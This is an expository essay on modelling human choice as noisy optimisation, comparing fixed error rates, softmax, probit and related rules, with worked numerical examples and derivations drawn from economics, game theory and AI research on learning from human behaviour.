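# Modelling people as noisy versions of optimal players

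## What it means to be closer to optimal than to random

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often model a person as a noisy optimiser, who usually makes the best available choice but sometimes errs. To build such a model, they work out the best choice and then add errors to it. Economists use these models to explain bids in auctions and moves in laboratory games. Computer scientists use them to infer what people want from what they do, and to simulate the people a machine will later work with. All these uses depend on the assumption that human behaviour is closer to the best possible behaviour than to random behaviour, which could be false.

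Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) claim in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that "people generally act closer to optimal than to random chance". They relied on this claim to train imitations of human players in a cooking video game from little data. They present it as an intuition and give no formula for "closer". Elsewhere in the paper they make the weaker claim that people do better than random behaviour would in the vast majority of tasks. Someone who gets a tenth of the way from chance to the optimum satisfies the weaker claim but not the stronger one. Neither claim is true or false until someone defines "optimal", "random" and "closer".

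### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. For example, a commuter's policy might be to take the bus whenever it rains and to cycle nine times out of ten on dry mornings. The *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. For a commuter who cares only about time, it could be the minutes saved. (Computer scientists usually say reward, and economists say utility.) Since outcomes often depend on luck, we compare policies by their expected payoff, which is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

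The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected payoff. A shopper who wants only to save money follows it by always buying from the cheapest stall. The *random policy* gives every available action the same probability, as when a diner rolls a die to choose among six dishes.

Two more terms apply when the payoff depends on other people. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. If you want to meet a friend who usually waits at the north exit of the station, the best response is to go there. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Everyone driving on the right is an example, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. The same is true of everyone driving on the left, so a game can have more than one equilibrium.

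### Simon and Luce

The people who started this line of work did not believe that anyone really optimises. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, ranks all outcomes consistently and can calculate which option is best. Simon wrote that actual people manage at best "an extremely crude and simplified approximation" to this. In his example, a man selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it, so $16,000 and $25,000 are equally satisfactory to him. Simon applied the same idea to chess, where sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow roughly 10²⁴ sequences. By looking only for moves that lead to clearly won positions, he cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions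 he tested.

This became the theory of bounded rationality, which is less closely related to the noisy optimiser than people sometimes suggest. Simon's seller follows a definite rule that takes less effort than optimising, and he falls short of the optimum because of that rule, not because of random slips. Later modellers share Simon's view that limited knowledge and computing power keep people away from the optimum. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) complained that the economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any deviation from utility maximisation, and so applied the same word to bounded rationality and sheer whim.

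The lecture also warns that a market can look as if every buyer optimised even when none of them do. Becker had shown that demand curves slope downwards under many decision rules, including some quite irrational ones, because a price rise changes what buyers can afford whatever rule they follow. Finding out how close people are to optimal therefore requires looking at individual choices.

The probabilities came from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) gave each option a positive weight and took the probability of choosing it to be its share of the total. If tea has weight 3 and coffee weight 1, a person picks tea three times out of four. If juice is added with weight 2, the probability of tea falls to a half and that of coffee to a sixth, but tea is still three times as likely as coffee. The core of Luce's choice axiom is that this ratio stays constant.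 Equal weights give the random policy, and when the best option's weight is much larger than the others, the result is very nearly the optimal policy. According to the research blog Decision Science News, Luce proposed the axiom as a simple theory with many testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes softmax, the most common choice rule in machine learning, as an instance of Luce's axiom in which a single number moves behaviour from random to optimal. Within that range, "closer to optimal" has an obvious meaning. But a person's behaviour falls within the range only if their errors have the form that softmax prescribes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human errors are systematic, meaning that people repeat them in the same direction, so they do not average out. For such people,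 we need a measure of distance that also applies to behaviour that softmax cannot produce.

### Three measures and one example

Suppose that three actions pay 10, 9 and 0, and that people always take the one that pays 9.

The most natural measure for an economist is the share of the payoff gap that people close:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{people's payoff} - \text{random payoff}}{\text{optimal payoff} - \text{random payoff}}$$

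The random policy earns (10 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6.33 on average, so people are (9 − 6.33)/(10 − 6.33), or 73%, of the way from random to optimal.

One can instead compare how often each action occurs. People's choice frequencies for 10, 9 and 0, in that order, are (0, 1, 0), the optimal policy's are (1, 0, 0) and the random policy's are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The distance from people, measured as the sum of squared differences, is 2 for the optimal policy and 0.67 for the random one.

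The remaining measure is predictive loss, usually log loss, which treats each policy as a forecast of what people will do. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each observed choice, so it rises as those probabilities fall. A perfect forecast scores 0. The random policy gave the observed action a probability of one third and scores 1.10. The optimal policy gave it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite.

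| Measure | People against the optimal policy | People against the random policy | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1.00 below | 2.67 above | optimal |
| Squared distance between frequencies | 2 | 0.67 | random |
| Log loss of the policy as a forecast | infinite | 1.10 | random |

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose people take the best action 70% of the time and the worthless one 30% of the time. By squared distance they are now nearer to optimal (0.18 against 0.25), yet they earn only 7, which closes 18% of the payoff gap. Squared distance doesn't account for how much payoff a mistake loses. With *n* actions and a single best one, people are nearer to optimal than to random by squared distance when they take the best action with a probability above (1 + 1/*n*)/2, regardless of how they divide their choices among the other actions. The threshold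 is two thirds for three actions and falls towards one half as the number of actions grows.

Log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an action that someone takes even once. If people took the best action 999 times in 1,000 and the next best once, they would close 99.97% of the payoff gap between random and optimal play, but the optimal policy would still have an infinite log loss. This is one practical reason why modellers add errors to the optimal policy before they compare it with data.

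The conflict also arises with real data, in the cooking game of Yang and colleagues. Players have six actions at each time step, and because the game's clock runs fast, people spend around 55% of the steps waiting. The near-optimal program never waits, so people match it on at most 45% of steps, below the 58% threshold for six actions. If the program settles on one action at each step, people in this game are nearer to random than to the program by squared distance, and this is the setting for which Yang and colleagues made their assumption. Yang and colleagues also tuned three simulated players to human data. The one whose score came closest to people's had a log loss of 3.19 on people's actual moves, worse than the 1.79 that a uniform guess among six actions would get. They concede that it is not obvious how to judge the quality of a human model.

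Economists had this argument three decades earlier over first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Experimenters had found that people's bids differed from the equilibrium bids and took this as evidence against the theory. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) replied that the deviations should be measured by how much expected payoff bidders lost, and that by this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models.

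How close a bid is to optimal depends heavily on whether we measure the bid itself or the payoff it brings. Suppose a bidder values an object at $6, and her only rival is equally likely to bid anything from $0 to $5. Her best bid is $3, which wins with probability 0.6 and brings her $1.80 on average. If she bids $3.60 instead, she wins with probability 0.72 and gets $1.73 on average, so overbidding by 20% reduces her expected payoff by only 4%.

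In a comment with the same title as Harrison's article, *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Cox, Smith and Walker disputed his premise that payoffs are the "more natural" thing to test and defended their use of bids. Payoffs are the right measure of whether bidders have much reason to change what they do. But when the payoff curve is this flat, careful and careless bidders earn nearly the same, so payoffs hardly distinguish them. The extra 60 cents also matters to the seller, who receives the bid.

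### Optimal against whom, random over what

Even after settling on a measure, one has to fix its two endpoints, and neither comes for free.

In a game, "optimal" can mean playing one's part in a Nash equilibrium or playing a best response to what the other players actually do. The two can differ when the others depart from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. This is also the random policy, so under the first definition the claim that people are closer to optimal than to random has no content. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, the best response is to play paper every round. This gains a quarter of a point on average if a win counts 1 and a loss −1, while the equilibrium mixture gains nothing on average against this or any other opponent. A player who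 notices the opponent's habit and always plays paper is therefore optimal under the second definition but far from optimal under the first.

Fudenberg and Levine (1997) point out in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* that, in a game with several moves, an action that is a mistake given how opponents actually play may still be the best one given what the player has had a chance to learn about them. When they bounded players' losses with this in mind, the average loss was between $0.03 and $0.64 per player, in experiments with stakes of $2 to $30.

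Yang and colleagues' program is near-optimal in the equilibrium sense. It learned by playing with copies of itself, so it is approximately a best response to a partner who plays just as it does. A human cook with a human partner may have good reasons to do something else, such as waiting for the other cook to clear a narrow passage, and that would count as an error in a comparison with the program.

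The random policy has a different weakness. It depends on how the modeller lists the actions. In the earlier example with payoffs of 10, 9 and 0, suppose the modeller splits the worthless action into two worthless actions. The random policy now earns 4.75, and people who always take 9 have closed 81% of the gap instead of 73%, although their behaviour hasn't changed. If the modeller instead removes the worthless action, the random policy earns 9.5, and the same people do worse than chance.

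Simon distinguished all the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set that the person "considers", and he treated both as things the modeller has to supply before the analysis starts. A random baseline could draw on either set. Including a worthless action that nobody would consider lowers the baseline and makes people look better. This effect can be very large in long tasks. To deliver one soup in the cooking game, a player has to carry three onions to a pot, start the pot, collect the soup in a dish and take it to the counter. A player who pressed buttons at random would almost never finish, so nearly anyone who understands the game beats that baseline. A baseline that picked at random among sensible plans, such as which onions to fetch and who carries the dish, would be much harder to beat, and the same player might look ordinary in comparison.

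## Adding errors by a fixed rate or by softmax

To predict people, a modeller has to give some probability to actions that an optimal player would never take. The two most common ways of doing this, a fixed error rate and softmax, imply very different mistakes.

### The two formulas

Under a *fixed error rate*, written ε (epsilon), a person takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all *n* actions, including the best one. If there is a single best action, this gives

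$$P(\text{best}) = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad P(\text{each other action}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

Computer scientists call this rule epsilon-greedy.

Under *softmax*, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its payoff *u* times a number β (beta), called the *precision*:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta u_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u_b}}$$

A precision of zero gives the random policy, and as precision grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Economists call this rule logit choice, and computer scientists often call it Boltzmann rationality. Some write it with a "temperature" of 1/β instead of the precision β.

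Here are both rules for the three actions that pay 10, 9 and 0:

| | Fixed rate, ε = 0.3 | Softmax, β = 0.1 | Softmax, β = 1 | Softmax, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 10 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| Probability of 9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Probability of 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.00003 | almost nil |
| Average payoff | 8.90 | 7.98 | 9.73 | 9.99 |
| Share of payoff gap closed | 70% | 45% | 93% | 99.8% |

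With a fixed rate, a mistake that loses 1 point is as likely as a mistake that loses 10. Under softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is the exponential of the precision β times the difference in their payoffs, so at a precision of 1 each extra point of lost payoff makes an action 2.7 times less likely. The softmax chooser with precision 1 therefore earns more than the fixed-rate chooser, even though it takes the best action less often (73% against 80%). A fixed-rate chooser earns the optimal payoff with probability 1 − ε and the random policy's average payoff otherwise, so on average it always closes a share 1 − ε of the gap between the random policy's payoff and the optimal one.

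Under both rules, people never take a worse action more often than a better one, so both are *monotone choice rules*. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) also requires that a better action always be strictly more likely. The fixed rate doesn't meet this requirement because it makes the actions worth 9 and 0 equally likely.

The rules also differ in how heavily they penalize a lapse. Suppose someone hits the wrong key and takes the worthless action. That choice has a log loss of 2.3 under the fixed rate and 10.3 under softmax with precision 1. A few such lapses can therefore make softmax look like a bad model of someone who otherwise follows it closely.

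Both rules are in current use. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), which models how consumers choose among airlines, uses the fixed rate, with softmax only as a robustness check. Researchers can tell the rules apart in experiments where the best choice is known, because softmax predicts fewer mistakes when a mistake would reduce the player's payoff more. Some evidence from games goes against a single error rate. According to *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), Lim and Neary found that 2.25% of their subjects made mistakes when the best response was also the strategy they preferred, and 20.85% did when it was the one they liked less. But the paper interprets these deviations as intentional, and neither rule describes deliberate attempts to get one's own way.

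### Trembling hands

In game theory, the fixed rate began as a way of choosing between Nash equilibria. The German economist Reinhard Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced what became known as the "trembling hand". As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains it, Selten assumed that at each decision a player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε. Some unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and it gives every action a positive probability. If *s*(*a*) is the probability with which the player means to take action *a*, and σ(*a*) is its probability during a lapse, the player actually takes it with probability

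$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,s(a) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(a)$$

Under the fixed-rate rule, a player who lapses is equally likely to take any action. The error rate doesn't depend on what the player intended or on how much the mistake lowers their payoff.

Selten then let ε shrink to zero. A Nash equilibrium is *perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in games with ever rarer mistakes, for at least one pattern of mistakes. Mistakes disappear in the limit, so this concept does not predict how often people make them.

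Mistakes that rare can still determine which equilibrium is selected. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) contains an example, retold here as a dinner. Ben brings wine, beer or milk, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to him whatever Ann makes. Ann makes curry or cake without knowing what he will bring. She gets 2 if the drink goes with the dish and 0 if it doesn't. Wine goes with both dishes, beer only with curry, and milk only with cake.

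Ben's best choice is always wine, so Ann is indifferent, and there is a Nash equilibrium with either dish. Suppose the shop is out of beer. Ben's only possible mistake is then to bring milk, and even a tiny chance of that gives Ann a reason to prefer cake, so only the equilibrium with cake is perfect. When beer is back in stock, Ann's best dish depends on whether Ben is more likely to bring milk or beer by mistake. Selten's definition allows any pattern of vanishing mistakes, so both equilibria are perfect. The curry equilibrium is therefore perfect only when the shop stocks beer, even though Ben would never want to bring it.

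Van Damme gives this sensitivity to worthless options as one motive for the work of the American economist Roger Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*. Myerson tied mistakes to their cost. In his version, if action *a* earns a player less than action *b*, then

$$P(a) \le \varepsilon\,P(b)$$

where ε again shrinks to zero. The limits are the *proper equilibria*. Every finite game has at least one, and all of them are perfect. At the dinner, milk costs Ben 2 and beer costs him 1, so milk has to become far rarer than beer, and Ann makes curry. Even so, the worthless option still matters, because without beer the only proper equilibrium is the one with cake.

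Myerson's condition uses only the ranking of mistakes by how much they lower a player's payoff. A mistake that lowers it slightly more than another must be vanishingly rare in comparison. In *Extended proper equilibrium*, Milgrom and Mollner extend the ranking across players, so that everyone considers a mistake that loses one player nothing more likely than a mistake that lowers another player's payoff. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, object that Myerson's thought experiment gives no reason why severe mistakes should be so much rarer, and offer a justification based on the players' strategic choices.

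Another possible reason is that avoiding mistakes takes effort. In van Damme and Weibull's model, each player chooses an error rate and pays more the lower it is. In one version of the cost, the player's best choice is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \text{loss}}$$

where δ measures how burdensome care is, and the loss is what an average lapse costs. For payoffs of 10, 9 and 0, a lapse that picks at random loses 3.67 on average, so with δ = 1 the error rate is 21%. If all payoffs are ten times larger, it falls to 2.7%. People therefore make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But within a single decision the modeller still fixes how lapses divide among the actions, so 9 and 0 remain equally likely.

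Softmax makes serious mistakes rarer within a decision as well, though it doesn't always lead to Myerson's answer. If Ben chooses by softmax, milk is e^(−β) times as likely as beer, and this ratio goes to zero as his precision grows, just as Myerson requires. But the more precise Ben is, the less it matters what Ann cooks. If both have a precision of 5 and Ann knows how often Ben slips, she makes curry only 52% of the time, because the wrong dish loses her only about a hundredth of a point on average. A player in Myerson's sense would almost always avoid even that loss.

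### Softmax from misread payoffs

The softmax formula follows from assuming that people measure the value of each option with some error and then choose the option with the highest measured value. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) models people this way. Economists call this a *random-utility model*.

Suppose a person perceives the payoff of each action *a* as *u*ₐ plus an independent random error. The distribution of the errors then determines the choice probabilities. Softmax results if the errors follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

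The derivation takes a few lines. A Gumbel error with scale 1/β is below *x* with probability exp(−e^(−βx)). The perceived payoff of action *b* is therefore below *v* with probability

$$\exp\left(-e^{-\beta (v-u_b)}\right) = \exp\left(-w_b\,e^{-\beta v}\right), \qquad \text{where } w_b = e^{\beta u_b}$$

The number *w* is the action's weight in the softmax formula. The person takes action *a* if its perceived payoff is some value *v* and all the others are below *v*. Differentiating the expression above gives the probability density of *a*'s perceived payoff at *v*, and multiplying the density by the corresponding probabilities for all the other actions adds up the weights in the exponent. If *W* is the sum of all the weights, including *a*'s own, then

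$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta\, w_a\, e^{-\beta v} \exp\left(-W e^{-\beta v}\right) dv = \frac{w_a}{W}$$

The function exp(−*W*e^(−βv)) rises from 0 to 1 as *v* goes from minus infinity to infinity. The integrand is *w*ₐ/*W* times the derivative of this function, so the integral is *w*ₐ/*W*, which is the softmax probability.

The standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28/β, where β is the precision, so a person with a precision of 1 typically misreads each payoff by a bit more than one point. Errors of this size often make a payoff of 9 look better than one of 10, but hardly ever make a payoff of 0 look better than either.

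When options are risky, the error can be added to their expected value. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) adds Gumbel errors to the expected utilities of two lotteries and obtains the same kind of formula for the probability that a person picks one of them.

The same mathematics also describes people who make no mistakes, because the random term may stand for something that the person knows and the modeller doesn't. A commuter who takes the slower bus may be misjudging the travel time, or may have a friend on board. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the commuter. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* discusses a model by Goldin and Reck in which people behave as if every option except the default carried a penalty. Goldin and Reck count a fraction of that penalty as real and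 the rest as a mistake. Since people's choices in this model depend only on the whole penalty, a modeller can't infer the fraction from their choices.

### Probit

The normal distribution might seem a more natural choice for the errors, and it leads to a rule called *probit*. For two actions with independent errors of standard deviation *s*, the probability of taking *a* rather than *b* is

$$P(a) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_a-u_b}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

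where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For three or more actions there is no comparably simple formula, and modellers usually have to calculate the probabilities numerically.

Probit and softmax give similar probabilities for small mistakes. If the normal errors have the same standard deviation as the Gumbel errors at precision 1, a person choosing between 10 and 9 takes the 10 with probability 0.71 under probit and 0.73 under softmax. The two rules differ much more for large mistakes, because extreme errors are much rarer under a normal distribution. Between 10 and 0, a softmax chooser takes the 0 about once in 22,000 choices and a probit chooser about once in 57 million. Probit therefore fits someone who occasionally hits the wrong key even worse than softmax does. Its advantage is that normal errors can easily be correlated across actions,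 which helps when two options resemble each other.

### The units of precision

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the choice probabilities under softmax, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. A softmax shopper who cares only about money is therefore as likely to overpay by $1 on a $10 lunch as on a $1,000 laptop.

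Under softmax with precision 1, multiplying the payoffs by ten, from 10, 9 and 0 to 100, 90 and 0, cuts the probability of the second-best action from 27% to 0.005%. Under a fixed rate, that probability stays at 10%, because only the ranking of the actions matters. Both predictions are hard to believe in general. A fixed rate implies that people are as careless with their life savings as with pocket money, and a constant precision implies that they almost stop making mistakes whenever the stakes rise tenfold.

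Unlike ε, precision has units. They are one over payoff, so a precision of 1 per dollar is the same as 1 per 100 cents. Pitis points out that choices reveal only the product of precision and the scale of the payoffs. Someone who picks the better of two actions 73% of the time could be comparing 10 with 9 at a precision of 1, or 100 with 90 at a precision of 0.1. Comparing precision between people or between tasks therefore requires measuring the payoffs in a common unit. This is easy for laboratory games played for money, provided that people care about the money in proportion to its amount. When the modeller has to infer the payoffs, they can't distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing using the choices alone.

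### Removing and copying options

Suppose the action paying 0 is removed. Under softmax, people are still 2.72 times as likely to take the 10 as the 9, because the weights of those two actions haven't changed. With a fixed error rate of 0.3, people who err now pick at random from two actions instead of three, so they take the 9 more often. The probabilities of taking the 10 and the 9 become 0.85 and 0.15, and their ratio falls from 8 to 5.7.

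This is the constant ratio of Luce's axiom, and the property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under a fixed rate, the ratio between the best action and any other is

$$1 + \frac{n(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

so it grows with the number of actions on the list, even if nobody would consider most of them. Adding ten more worthless actions to the original three raises it from 8 to 31. A modeller who estimates ε in one task can't simply carry it over to a task with a longer list.

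Probit also lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, though the effect is milder. With the same normal errors as before, people are 2.4 times as likely to take the 10 as the 9 when these are the only actions. Adding a second action that pays 9 raises the ratio between the 10 and either 9 to 2.6. Pitis cites a proof by Yellott (1977) that, with three or more options and independent errors that all follow the same distribution, the property holds only if the errors are Gumbel. The property is also one of the axioms from which theorists derive softmax directly. To test whether it holds, Pitis suggests picking two actions and checking whether the ratio of their probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed.

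For people, the relative probability of two options often should change when a third is added. The standard objection to softmax comes from the economist Gérard Debreu (1960), and a later version uses buses. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Softmax now gives each option a probability of one third, so the commuter takes a bus two thirds of the time. It would be more sensible to predict that they still drive half the time and divide the other half between the buses. The fixed-rate rule makes the same bad prediction as softmax if the person breaks ties at random.

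Copies of a bad option can do even more damage. If ten actions are worth 9, rather than just one, the softmax chooser with precision 1 picks the action worth 10 only 21% of the time, down from 73%. The fixed-rate chooser still picks it 72.5% of the time, because they choose a copy only when they lapse. In Pitis's example with text, a language model chooses by softmax among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The paraphrases together receive 91% of the probability and the distinct answer receives 9%.

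In the random-utility story, the fault lies in the assumption of independent errors. A commuter who overrates the red bus will surely overrate the blue one too, because they are the same bus in different paint. If the errors for the two buses are identical, the buses always tie, and the commuter drives half the time. Probit can represent this by correlating the errors. *Nested logit*, which Pitis recommends, sorts similar options into groups instead. People choose within group *k* by softmax with a precision β*ₖ*, and they choose the group itself with probability

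$$P(k) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta_k}\,\ln \sum_{a \in k} e^{\beta_k u_a}\right)$$

where μ is the precision of the choice between groups. For two identical buses and a car of equal value, the groups have weights of 2^(μ/β*ₖ*) and 1. If μ equals β*ₖ*, the buses get two thirds, as in ordinary softmax. If μ is half of β*ₖ*, they get 59%, and as μ becomes very small relative to β*ₖ*, their share approaches one half.

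Alternatively, the modeller can multiply each softmax weight by a starting probability, such as ½ for the car and ¼ for each bus. At a precision of zero, the model then predicts that people follow these starting probabilities instead of the random policy. With either remedy, the modeller must first decide which options are really the same, because the choice rule doesn't determine this. The list of actions therefore affects the predictions as well as the random baseline against which modellers compare people.

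### Combining the two kinds of error

People may misjudge payoffs and also have lapses, so it is natural to combine the rules. With probability ν (nu), a person picks at random, and otherwise they choose by softmax:

$$P(a) = \frac{\nu}{n} + (1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta u_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u_b}}$$

Suppose someone takes the actions paying 10, 9 and 0 in 80%, 19% and 1% of cases. No fixed error rate can match this, because it would make the two mistakes equally common. The best-fitting softmax has a precision of about 0.9 and predicts 71%, 29% and 0.009%, which makes the worthless action more than a hundred times too rare. The combined rule reproduces all three frequencies with ν = 0.03 and β = 1.48. This fit isn't evidence that the person makes two kinds of error, because the rule has two adjustable parameters and three frequencies that sum to 1 contain only two independent numbers. Testing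 the rule would require keeping ν and β fixed and predicting the same person's choices at other payoffs.

The random part doesn't have to be uniform. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that models people as following a habitual default policy with some probability and choosing by softmax otherwise. The default can reflect social norms, so a person acting out of habit does something ordinary rather than random. They chose this model for the incentives it gives the robot and didn't fit it to human behaviour.

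People can also make errors before they choose, while working out the odds. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people judge which of two bingo cages is more likely to be the right one. Its model adds normally distributed errors to their calculation of the odds and then Gumbel errors to their comparison of the two expected rewards. Averaging over the calculation errors gives a rule called mixed logit. A larger prize makes the comparison errors less important, as in ordinary softmax, but someone who has calculated that the wrong cage is more likely will pick it however large the prize.

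## Reasons why a limited decision-maker would choose by softmax

A person who misreads payoffs chooses by softmax only if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for assuming this. Four other derivations avoid the assumption, though only some of them describe what goes on in a person's mind. One starts from what the modeller doesn't know, another from the effort of departing from a habit, a third from the effort of finding out what the options are worth, and the fourth from axioms about consistent choice.

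### Maximum entropy

Suppose a modeller knows how much someone earns on average but not how they choose. For the three actions that pay 10, 9 and 0, let the average be 9.5. Many policies fit. The person might take the 10 in 95% of cases and the 0 in the rest, or might take the 10 and the 9 half the time each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, choose among such policies by looking for the one with the highest *entropy*, which is

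$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

Entropy is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and highest for the random policy. By maximising entropy, the modeller assumes as little as possible beyond the known average.

To find this policy, one maximises the entropy plus β times the expected payoff, where β is a multiplier that enforces the required average. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

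$$-\log p_a - 1 + \beta u_a + c = 0$$

where the constant *c* makes the probabilities sum to 1. So *p*ₐ is proportional to e^(βuₐ), which is softmax, and the multiplier is the precision. Jeon and colleagues show that each shortfall from the best payoff corresponds to exactly one precision, and that a smaller shortfall means a higher precision. Someone who earns as much as the random policy gets a precision of zero, and someone who earns less gets a negative one, which makes bad options more likely than good ones. For an average of 9.5, the precision is 0.40, and the probabilities of the 10, the 9 and the 0 are 59%, 40% and 1%.

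This forecast has a log loss of 0.72 for every policy that averages 9.5, because the loss depends on the person's behaviour only through their average payoff. Every other forecast scores worse than 0.72 if the person follows the softmax policy, so no other forecast can guarantee a loss this low. The guarantee holds even for someone who follows a fixed rule and never makes a random slip, so it's a reason for the modeller to use softmax but not a reason to think that the person does.

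Jeon and colleagues go further and conclude that softmax and satisficing, Simon's term for what his house seller does, are "in fact equivalent". This treats an average payoff as a threshold, but the seller applies his threshold to each offer. A satisficer who accepts anything worth at least 8, and who comes across the three options in random order, takes the 10 and the 9 half the time each and never takes the 0. He averages 9.5, so the modeller would describe him by the softmax policy above and wrongly expect him to choose the 10 more often than the 9. Maximum entropy is a good argument for softmax when the modeller knows only the average payoff, but not once the modeller can observe the choices themselves.

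### The cost of leaving a default policy

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) instead make an assumption about the person. The person starts from a *default policy*, the probabilities with which they would act without thinking. Thinking takes them to a different policy, at a cost.

They derive the cost from three assumptions about narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on how probable the result was beforehand, less probable results cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Picking one option out of eight takes three halvings, so it must cost three times as much as picking one out of two. Since probabilities multiply while costs add, the cost has to be proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. If *p*⁰ is the default policy and *p* is the policy the person ends up with,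 the average cost of the change is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{p^0_a}$$

A high β means that thinking is cheap. The person's best policy maximises the expected payoff minus this cost:

$$\sum_a p_a u_a - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{p^0_a}$$

To solve the problem, define a candidate policy

$$p^*_a = \frac{p^0_a\, e^{\beta u_a}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p^0_b\, e^{\beta u_b}$$

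This definition can be turned around to express each payoff *u*ₐ through *p*\*, *p*⁰ and *Z*. After that substitution, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{p^*_a}$$

The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The sum in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only if *p* equals *p*\*. So *p*\* is the best policy.

The default probabilities therefore multiply the exponentials, just as the starting probabilities did for the car and the buses. If the default is uniform, these probabilities cancel and leave ordinary softmax. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, can therefore describe softmax as optimal for someone who is initially indifferent between their actions and has limited energy to investigate them. With any other default, a person with zero precision acts out of habit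 rather than uniformly at random.

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, which save her 10, 9 and 0 minutes. Out of habit, she takes the second route on 90% of days and each of the others on 5%.

| Precision | Route saving 10 | Route saving 9 | Route saving 0 | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 8.60 |
| 1 | 13% | 87% | almost nil | 9.13 |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | almost nil | 9.53 |
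| 5 | 89% | 11% | almost nil | 9.89 |

At a precision of 1, she would take the best route 73% of the time under ordinary softmax, but with her habit she takes it 13% of the time. Taking it every day would save her 1.4 minutes compared with following her habit, but the effort would be equivalent to losing ln 20 = 3.0 minutes, because her default chance of taking that route is only one in twenty. In general, the habitual option remains more likely than a better one as long as β times the payoff difference is smaller than the logarithm of the ratio of their default probabilities. Here that logarithm is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, so at a precision of 1 she is more likely to take her usual route whenever the best route is less than 2.89 minutes faster.

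Softmax weighted by a default is therefore not a monotone choice rule. The commuter takes a worse route far more often than the best one, and this error is systematic. The table also shows that with a precision of zero she already closes 62% of the payoff gap between the random policy and the optimal one. So a person with good habits can clearly be "closer to optimal than to random" without weighing any payoffs, and the model doesn't explain where those habits came from.

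Pitis notes that engineers also use the formula to tune language models on human feedback, with the untuned model as the default. It also underlies game-playing programs that search for strong moves while staying close to human play.

Ortega and Braun take up an old objection to theories of this kind as descriptions of how people think. Weighing payoffs against the effort of thinking is harder than finding the best action, so a person too limited to find the best action can hardly be doing the weighing. They reply that the person never solves the harder problem. She considers options at random, remembers the best one so far, and stops when her time or patience runs out. In their example, the options are worth between 1 and 10, each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, and the best number of draws is 35.

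Ortega and Braun prove that the choice probabilities from such a search approach softmax as the number of draws grows, with the number of draws acting as the precision. I think this is weak support for softmax, though, because with many draws both rules almost always pick the best option, so they must agree. With few draws they can differ a lot. Unlike a softmax chooser, a searcher who keeps the best of her draws uses only the ranking of the options, so she would behave the same way if the second route saved 1 minute instead of 9.

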